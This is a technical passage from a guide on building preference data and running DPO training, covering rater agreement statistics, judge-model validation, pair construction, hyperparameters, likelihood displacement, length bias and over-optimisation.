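A simple model relates kappa to the accuracy of the labels. If every pair has a right answer, A and B are right equally often, and each rater independently finds the right answer with probability *p*, then kappa equals (2*p* − 1)². A kappa of 0.49 corresponds to 85 per cent correct labels, and a kappa of 0.2 to 72 per cent. If three raters were each right 72 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be correct about 81 per cent of the time.

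Good raters can still disagree. The rubric may be ambiguous, in which case developers should rewrite it. The two explanations may be about equally good, in which case the pair is a tie. Novices and physicists may also want different things from an explanation. Unless the prompt states the reader's level, their conflicting labels shrink the reward gap that DPO fits.

Kappa can also be low when raters agree on nearly everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for this reason, since most items in its human checks were expected to get the same label. It reports alternatives such as PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. For example, two raters might check 100 explanations for errors. If both find an error in 2, neither finds one in 90, and each flags 4 that the other passes, they agree on 92 per cent. PABAK is then 0.84, but kappa is only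 0.29. For explanations, the lower number is the more useful warning, because the raters agree on just 2 of the 10 explanations that either flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas for human raters on 20 datasets. Alpha was 0.60 for the quality of summaries and 0.28 for a set of preferences between text answers, but only 0.01 to 0.12 for preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips. The paper recommends an alpha of at least 0.2 before considering replacing people with a judge model. Below 0.1, even a model that answered at random began to pass the paper's test.

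### Checking a judge model before it labels at scale

A judge model can label far more pairs than people can, but it will repeat any systematic error throughout the dataset, so developers should compare it with people first. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples. They leave out each person in turn and test whether the judge matches the others about as well as that person does, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. They prefer this test to a kappa or accuracy score because there is no accepted cut-off for a good enough score.

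Their test needs the same people to label every example, which is often impractical. The version by Omar and colleagues needs only three or more human labels per example, and anyone can provide them. It repeatedly draws three of these labels, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by up to 10%. If people reach an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, and the mixed panel's alpha has to stay reliably above 0.34. About 100 examples are often enough.

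Across 18 judge models, 35 per cent of the combinations of judge and dataset passed with a standard prompt, and 47 per cent passed when each judge used its best prompt. Results depended most on the task. No judge passed on a dataset about persuasion, where alpha among people was 0.31 and replacing a person with a judge lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. A judge that can spot a false statement about ice may therefore still be poor at predicting which explanation readers will find convincing.

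*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge whose kappa with human labels is below about 0.41. This fixed cut-off is hard to apply to tasks on which people disagree. Under the simple model above, if two people agree with a kappa of 0.28, a judge that was always right would reach a kappa of only 0.53 with either of them. The guide's other advice is easier to apply. It recommends adjusting the judge's prompt on separate examples from those used to test it, choosing the test examples at random, and collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition.

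Researchers should also check the judge's agreement with people on each criterion in the rubric separately. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judge models with a human consensus on seven criteria for answering users with symptoms of psychosis. Overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but those for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

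Developers who use two judge models can concentrate human labelling on the answers where the judges disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, had two judges assess 3,000 answers. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disputed answers and 252 of the undisputed ones without seeing either judge's verdict. The undisputed sample is necessary because both judges can make the same mistake. One judge tended to be stricter than the human, and the other more lenient. The researchers used the stricter judge, which was also slightly closer to the human labels. A strict judge suits explanations too, because a lenient one would let false explanations through as chosen outputs.

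Comparing a judge's ratings with human labels cannot reveal a bias that the judge shares with the labelers. If both overlook a wrong cause in a well-written explanation, their ratings will agree and the judge will pass the comparison.

### Turning ratings into pairs

Five explanations of one answer might have average ratings of 4.6, 4.2, 3.9, 2.8 and 2.8. They form ten possible pairs, one of which is a tie.

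| Rule | Pairs | Times each explanation is chosen | Pairs affected if the 4.6 is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every untied pair | 9 | 4, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 4 of 9 |
| Gap of at least 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 of 6 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 1 |

Using every untied pair makes full use of expensive ratings and includes the finer distinctions among the three good explanations. But the nine pairs come from only five ratings, and a question with nine pairs counts nine times as much as a question with one unless developers give each of its pairs less weight. The closest pairs are also unreliable. If the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a gap of 0.3 has about a one in three chance of being in the wrong order, compared with about 6 per cent for a gap of 1.1.

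Requiring a rating gap of at least 1 removes the doubtful pairs and still gives the model three different examples of a good explanation, but no information about which of the three is best. Pairing only the best explanation with the worst gives each question equal weight and always uses the top explanation as the chosen one. However, it discards the explanations rated in between and depends entirely on two ratings. Here, developers would also have to choose at random between the two lowest-rated explanations.

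Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such rules in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, using samples from the model being trained, scored by a reward model. Pairing the best sample with the worst worked well with five samples per prompt, but the results stopped improving or got worse as the number rose to 200. The most reliable rejected output scored about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing it with an output two standard deviations above the average gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points more than the usual rule. The score was 34.6 per cent when the rejected output was instead one standard deviation above the average.

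The worst of 200 samples is probably one the model would hardly ever write, so learning to avoid it helps little. Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. With only five samples in total, this means pairing the best with the worst. But human ratings are expensive and noisy, so requiring a minimum gap between the two ratings seems the better default for them.

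### Ties

Raters should be allowed to declare a tie, since forcing a choice between equally good outputs adds a random label. Ordinary DPO makes no use of tied pairs, and the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping such pairs in the data with a nominal winner. In translation and summarisation, the trained models did worse at the task and stayed closer to the reference model. Staying closer makes sense because a pair that people split evenly on should leave the model's odds between the two outputs unchanged.

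Chen and colleagues also replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two models that give ties their own probability, Rao-Kupper and Davidson. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability that the first output wins is σ(*m* − α), where *m* is the DPO margin and α is a threshold below which judges can't see a difference. They set α to about 1.1, so that two equally good outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a loss based on either model, adding ties to the training data did not hurt performance. For most projects it is simpler to leave ties out of training. Keeping a record of them is still useful, because a large share of ties means that the candidates are too alike or the rubric is too vague.

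### How good the chosen output has to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort the responses to each prompt into five grades, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs of these responses. When the best response was always chosen, AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5, whatever the grade of the rejected response. When the worst was always rejected, scores rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved.

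Changing the chosen response in this way also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only about 1.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, arguing that a model can learn from the difference between two outputs even when both are worse than its own. They trained the same Tülu 3 model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as Tülu, over answers from the weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Tülu's average score over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much stronger models and cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements. They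 didn't label the new pairs but always chose the larger model's answer, which matched GPT-4o's preference 80.5 per cent of the time.

In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to use more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example. DPO could likewise make explanations far too long or overload them with analogies if the chosen ones were consistently a little longer or had one more analogy.

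Geng and colleagues also found that gains grew with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected outputs up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen outputs from a model much weaker than Tülu helped less than expected from the size of the gap, but once the chosen outputs were as good as Tülu's own, improving them further made little difference. Training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's outputs to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse, possibly because DPO was lowering the probability of rejected answers that were better than Tülu's own.

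Both studies find that poor chosen outputs limit the result, but they differ on how much is gained from chosen outputs that are better than the model's own. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Pan's largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng's average also covers maths, knowledge and programming. In either case, the chosen explanation should be at least as good as what the model already writes. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule during training. Before each pass over the data, the model writes a new answer to every prompt, and the method drops the pair if a reward model scores that answer above the chosen one. This improved DPO's results in tests on small models.

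### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a rejected output that closely resembles a good one but contains the error that matters. If the chosen explanation is "When water freezes, it takes up more room, so ice is less dense," an easy negative would be "Ice is light." It differs from the chosen text in length, detail and tone, and the model could learn to prefer any of these. A hard negative would be "When water freezes, it takes up less room, so ice is less dense." It has the same style and correct conclusion, but the cause is wrong.

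The chosen text and the hard negative begin with the same words, so the probabilities of those words cancel in the DPO margin. The learning signal starts at "more" and "less", where the error is.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximise the quality gap between the two outputs in a pair while others look for minimal differences, and argues that rejected outputs should reflect how the current model differs from the desired one. For explanations, this suggests choosing rejected explanations that show the model's actual faults. If the model already gets the cause right but rambles, a rejected explanation with a false cause will teach it little.

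Xiao's poor results with small gaps are not strong evidence against hard negatives. When a reward model gives two outputs similar scores, it is often unclear which is better, whereas a physicist knows exactly why the second ice explanation is worse. Lay raters may miss the error and rate both explanations similarly. A minimum-gap rule based on overall ratings would then delete the most valuable pairs, which is another reason to record correctness separately.

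Developers can collect hard negatives from the model's own fluent but wrong outputs, or make them by changing one step in a good explanation. They can also reuse a good text where it doesn't fit. In mathematics tutoring, for example, the rejected feedback may be a sound reply to a different mistake.

### Fresh samples and repeated rounds

On-policy data helps most when the chosen outputs are already good. When Pan and colleagues made 10 per cent of their data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain. With the high-quality responses, the score on a truthfulness test fell by about 2 points, so it makes sense to track accuracy separately when training a model to explain things.

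Sampling new rejected outputs from the current model adds little if the chosen outputs stay fixed. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with a small beta is then nearly the same as SFT on the chosen outputs, and in their experiment the two scored 37.6 and 35.8. This may explain a disappointing result from Sencar and colleagues. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the model trained on curated answers to the original model in 51 per cent of judgements and the reverse in 14 per cent. After DPO with the curated answers as the chosen outputs, they preferred the DPO model to the SFT model in 28 per cent of judgements and the reverse in 21 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model had probably already learned most of what it could from those answers during SFT.

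Iterative DPO repeats the sampling and labelling, so each round supplies new preferred and rejected explanations. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a standard version in which the latest model also becomes the reference model for the next round. This lets later rounds produce good explanations that the original model would almost never have written.

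Resetting the reference model after each round also lets the policy drift further from the original model. If the rewards stay the same and each round is optimized perfectly, every round multiplies the odds of one answer over another by the same factor, so three rounds at a beta of 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at 0.033. If the judge favors long answers, each round will push the model further toward them, so people should label some new samples every round.

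### Adding written reasons

A preference pair doesn't record why the rater preferred one output. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a short written reason to each pair and train the model to produce it as well:

$$-\log \sigma(m) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi_\theta(\text{reason} \mid x,\; y^{+} \succ y^{-})$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second is an SFT loss on the reason, given the prompt and both outputs, and γ sets its weight. A reason such as "the second text says that water shrinks when it freezes" points the model directly to the error. In experiments, this method needed as little as a third of the data that plain DPO did. With equal data, it raised the win rate against the SFT model by 8 to 9 per cent.

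Just and colleagues had language models, some with 8 billion parameters or fewer, write the reasons after the choice had been made. This takes little effort, but the model has to infer the rater's reason. If the rater simply picked the longer explanation, the model may generate a plausible reason about completeness, and training on it will then reinforce a bad label. Raters who copy out each error they find, as the rubric above requires, produce more trustworthy reasons with little extra work.

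## Running the training and recognising its failures

Even with good preference pairs, poor settings can cancel the benefit of DPO. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and beta. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination beat the worst by 295 Elo points, which means winning about 84 per cent of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

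### Choosing the settings

Developers first choose the reference model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source library, says the default is the model that the policy starts from. The library also has an option to update the reference during training, every 512 steps by default, which lets the policy move further from where it began. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to another training library, recommends a starting model that already writes text like that in the preference data. If it doesn't, the guide suggests a light round of SFT or collecting new pairs from the model itself.

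The next setting is beta, and its scale depends on whether the loss is normalised by length. With the ordinary loss, 0.1 is the usual starting value, and the sweeps in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) run from 0.01 to 0.3. *Olmo 3* uses a beta of 5, but its loss is length-normalised, dividing each output's log-ratio by its number of tokens. A beta of 5 in this loss is equivalent to 0.1 in the ordinary one when both explanations are 50 tokens long, and to 0.01 when both are 500. Using a beta of 5 in the ordinary loss would almost stop the model from learning. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares ordinary DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only the last improved on the starting model overall.

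A lower beta lets the policy drift further. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that redesign molecules, lowering beta or raising the learning rate produced larger improvements but molecules less like the originals. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) instead describes a larger beta as making updates more aggressive. Both effects exist because beta multiplies the gradient and also makes each pair's weight fade sooner. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, rescales every step by the recent size of the gradient. This largely cancels the multiplication but leaves the earlier fading.

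The learning rate sets the size of each step, and for DPO it is usually lower than for SFT. *OLMo* (2024) used 5 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter of its SFT rate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* tested rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and found 2 × 10⁻⁶ best. Olmo 3's two 7-billion-parameter models needed very different rates, 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the ordinary assistant and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the one trained to reason at length. Hugging Face's default of 1 × 10⁻⁶ is a reasonable place to start.

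Published settings are only a starting point, because Mahadik and colleagues found that they transfer badly between models and datasets. Combinations of settings that worked well on the two smallest Qwen3 models tended to work badly on the three larger ones. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination for one preference dataset was the worst of nine for another. Short trial runs were more informative, since the ranking of combinations after about 30 per cent of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. They ran each combination only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. Still, a developer can reasonably try a small grid of learning rates and betas on the actual model and data, pause every run early, and then finish only the best two or three.

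One pass over the data is now common. *GAW-PO* (2026), which follows an Olmo 3 recipe for its comparisons, uses one pass, 128 pairs per step, and a learning rate that rises over the first tenth of training and then declines. The first OLMo used three passes, which is still Hugging Face's default. With more passes, the model fits the recorded choices more closely, including the mistaken ones.

Developers can update all the model's parameters or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices whose product is added to some of its weights. LoRA needs much less memory, and turning off the added matrices recovers the reference model without storing a second copy. It also needs a higher learning rate than full training. Hugging Face suggests about 1 × 10⁻⁵, while *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports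 using 1 × 10⁻⁴, selected from a range of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, with a beta of 0.1 and one pass through the data.

By default, Hugging Face's library cuts off everything after the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and explanation combined, so a long explanation can lose its ending. If the only error in a rejected explanation comes after the cut, the chosen and rejected texts may become identical, and the model then learns nothing from the pair. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a precaution for one of its datasets, keeping only pairs in which both sequences fit within the limit.

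### Reading the curves

| Curve | Start | Healthy course | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.693 | Falls, then levels off | Near zero on training pairs, rising on held-out pairs |
| Margin | 0 | Rises and slows | Keeps growing while outputs get no better |
| Ranking accuracy | About 50% after the first steps | Rises on held-out pairs too | Near 100% on training pairs only |
| Log-probability of chosen outputs | Reference model's value | Steady or slightly higher | Long decline |
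| Log-probability of rejected outputs | Reference model's value | Moderate decline | Very steep decline |
| Length of newly written outputs | SFT model's average | Close to the chosen outputs' | Well above the chosen outputs' |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen output has the higher implicit reward. Like the loss, it measures only how the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one have changed since training began. Label errors also limit accuracy on held-out pairs. If 85 per cent of the labels are right, a model that always identified the better explanation would score only 85 per cent.

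Libraries may define the reward and margin curves differently. An example log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, taken 8 per cent of the way through a run, has a loss of 0.684, a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322. The rewards differ by 0.0214, but the logged margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that. The software probably multiplied by a beta of 0.1 twice. Developers can avoid such confusion by also recording the raw log-probabilities.

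Plotting the length curve takes extra work because DPO generates no text during training. Developers have to pause training at intervals and have the model answer a fixed set of prompts. A few hundred answers are enough to detect a large change in length, and people can also read them for errors.

### When the chosen output becomes less likely

Suppose training moves the log-probability of a chosen explanation from −40 to −45 and of the rejected one from −38 to −60. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.2, so the margin is 1.7 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.168. The loss, margin and ranking accuracy all look good, but the chosen explanation is now about 148 (*e*⁵) times less likely than before.

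In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to outputs as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The two exact explanations started with a combined probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so they had almost none to lose. The risk comes from the model's shared parameters, because an update that makes one explanation less likely also affects other texts with similar words or content, whose combined probability can be large.

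The gradients show how both outputs can fall at once. Write *g*⁺ for the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability and *g*⁻ for the rejected one's. A small DPO step moves the parameters along *g*⁺ − *g*⁻, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta^{+} = \lVert g^{+}\rVert^{2} - g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-}, \qquad \Delta^{-} = g^{+}\!\cdot g^{-} - \lVert g^{-}\rVert^{2}$$

The product *g*⁺·*g*⁻ is large when the same parameter changes would raise the log-probabilities of both outputs. If ‖*g*⁺‖² is 4, ‖*g*⁻‖² is 9 and the product is 5, the chosen output's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one's by 4, so the gap between them grows by 3, as the loss requires. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding formulas for probabilities. In its test on a small Qwen model, the chosen outputs' log-probability rose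 slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected outputs' fell throughout.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. They first trained the model with SFT on the preferred replies, then with DPO on one prompt, and recorded how far the preferred reply's probability fell. They averaged the results over ten runs with different prompts.

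| Model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Preferred reply's probability | Replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

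Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" did no harm, because the probability moved to versions of "Yes" with different capitalisation or spacing. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity or the interaction of many pairs and tokens, but this experiment shows that neither is a necessary cause.

This happens because of how a model scores possible next tokens. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies this by a list belonging to each token. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Suppose each list has only one number, for how negative the word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so training makes the hidden embedding less negative.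 Moving it by −1 changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both, because the subtraction cancels the negativity that "No" and "Never" share and that distinguishes them from "Yes".

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

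$$\text{CHES} = H^{+}\!\cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

Here *H*⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings across the chosen output, and *H*⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen output's probability. To test this, the researchers sorted a public preference dataset by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained three models on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen outputs fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

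The score also depends on length. If every token added the same amount in the same direction, a pair with a 50-token chosen output and an 80-token rejected one would score 50 × 80 − 50² = 1,500. Swapping the two lengths would give 80 × 50 − 80² = −2,400. The researchers therefore filtered data with a length-normalised version of the score, to avoid favouring pairs with long chosen outputs.

Their most serious result concerns safety training. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had lowered that of "Never" in favour of "No".

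The same could happen with explanations. If both texts in a pair correctly say that water expands as it freezes, and a reader prefers one for its wording, training may make the model less likely to give that correct cause. The hard negatives recommended earlier also carry this risk, because texts that differ only in "more" and "less" have very similar hidden embeddings. They are still worth using, but need closer monitoring than pairs with obvious differences.

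Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability tends to go to the output that was already most likely. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12, sampled 500 answers, and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. If a model's most likely explanation of the tides is wrong and appears in no pair, DPO could make it more likely too. That is a good reason to include the model's most common answers among the rejected outputs when they are wrong.

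A long decline in the chosen outputs' log-probability is the sign of displacement. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found this decline on both training and held-out pairs. A decline from an early peak does not prove displacement by itself. *ACPO* (2026) describes such a decline as displacement in models that take both images and text. But the chosen outputs' implicit reward ended at about +2, which means the trained model still gave them a higher probability than the reference model did.

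Developers can test whether a decline is harmful by sampling new explanations for the prompts where the chosen output's probability fell most and checking whether they are correct. If the model now gives the right cause in different words, nothing needs fixing. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

### Remedies for displacement

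Several proposed losses make it harder to reduce the loss on a pair by lowering the probability of both outputs. The table applies them to the example above, in which the log-probabilities moved from −40 and −38 to −45 and −60. If a loss rises, it penalises that change.

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.168 |
| DPO with an SFT term of weight 0.01 | 1.093 | 0.618 |
| DPO with an SFT term of weight 1 | 40.693 | 45.168 |
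| DPO-Positive, penalty factor 5 | 0.693 | 1.171 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.205 |
| Bounded-DPO, mixing factor 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.932 |

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen output, which directly rewards raising its probability. The weight on this loss is hard to set. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a beta of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the SFT term pushes on the chosen output at least ten times as hard as the DPO term, so training becomes close to SFT. This assumes that the software sums the SFT loss over tokens. If it averages instead, the push on a 100-token explanation is a hundredth as strong, so anyone copying a published weight has to check which version it was used with.

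DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the example, this raises the loss to 1.171. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still offset the penalty by lowering the rejected output's log-probability further, here by about another 25 points.

Bounded-DPO removes most of the benefit of suppressing the rejected output. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability of that output with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. If the mixture uses equal parts of each, suppressing the rejected output completely adds only 0.07 to the margin at a beta of 0.1. The chosen output then provably keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises. However, the proof covers only a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while some chosen outputs lose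 more than half their original probability.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected output's implicit reward by a factor below 1, which weakens the downward push on that output but still allows the move in the table. Yang, Jiang and colleagues show that a smaller factor protects the chosen output better but leaves a smaller margin, and they recommend a factor close to 1. With that choice, their models outperformed ordinary DPO on a benchmark of conversations. They also found that UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, contains pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are both just "Female." A model can't learn a preference from identical answers, however the loss is changed, so developers should delete such pairs.

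Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. They show that minimising the DPO loss also solves a version of the RLHF problem that penalises drift only on outputs in the data. If some output outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best policy for that version leaves every output in the data at no more than 37 per cent of its original probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect divides beta by the ratio of an output's current probability to its original one. With a beta of 0.1 and the chosen output's probability unchanged, the margin reaches 6 once the rejected output's log-probability has fallen by 3, whereas DPO needs a fall of 60. A pair therefore stops having much effect on training well before either output's log-probability has changed much. On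 Llama 3 8B Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Changing the data may work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but the drop returned when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the pairs is acceptable when a model writes and labels them, but it would waste most of the budget if physics teachers had labelled them.

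*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, trains on them in a way that accounts for their difficulty, and it outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them only to compare possible updates, not in a DPO-style loss. Neither paper tests its approach on explanations. For a small set of expensive pairs, a modest SFT term is probably the best thing to try first, because it is easy to add and its effect can be measured directly in the log-probability of the chosen outputs.

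### Outputs that keep getting longer

When the preferred responses in the data are slightly longer than the rejected ones, DPO can make a model's outputs much longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues measured this on two public datasets with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data.

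The formula for the best policy helps explain the amplification because it divides reward gaps by beta. If the fitted reward rises by 0.01 for each extra token, 40 extra tokens multiply the odds of an output by *e*⁴, or about 55, at a beta of 0.1, but by only 2.2 at a beta of 0.5. Park and colleagues did find that models trained with a smaller beta wrote longer answers.

They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but that length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variation on answers the trained model wrote. Checking the reward on held-out pairs would therefore miss the length bias, so developers have to sample new answers to detect it.

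Length-corrected DPO charges the policy a fixed cost α per token. Park and colleagues subtract α|*y*| from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The term with *Z* cancels as before, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y^{+}| - |y^{-}|)\big)$$

where *m* is the ordinary DPO margin and |*y*| is the number of tokens. With α at 0.01, a chosen explanation that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 to the margin before training starts. The pair's weight is then 0.38 instead of 0.5, because length already accounts for part of the reader's choice. If the chosen explanation is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. The model learns more from readers who preferred the shorter text.

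At equal average length, the models corrected for length won more comparisons than ordinary DPO models, by nearly 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. Without matching for length, the differences in win rate were not significant. GPT-4 judged the comparisons and tends to favour longer text, so similar win rates with shorter outputs are encouraging. The experiments used one model size and two datasets, and the correction does not address other problems, such as too many headings or analogies.

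Length-normalised DPO stops long outputs from accumulating a larger log-ratio merely because they have more tokens, but it doesn't penalise length. Hugging Face's library also has an option that reduces the weight of the tokens in the longer output that go beyond the length of the shorter one.

Explanations that get longer during training may also get better. The better of the two ice explanations at the start is several times as long as the other because it gives the cause. To tell whether extra text is useful or padding, a developer can compare explanations of similar length from before and after training, or delete the added sentences and see whether readers understand less.

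### Training past the best point

Even without displacement or padding, DPO training can continue after the outputs have stopped improving, because with one label per pair the loss can always fall a little further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the equivalent problem in RLHF. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels, and optimised a policy against the second. Past a certain point, further optimisation can lower the score from the first. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

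Performance can peak very early in training. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of one pass through the data. After that, only the length of the answers and the distance from the reference model kept growing. The length-corrected version improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40 per cent of its KL divergence and answers little more than half as long. Much of ordinary DPO's apparently fast learning was probably an increase in answer length. The Olmo 3 developers also found that scores rose and then fell, with the peak depending on the task, so they tuned the learning rate together with the amount of preference data.

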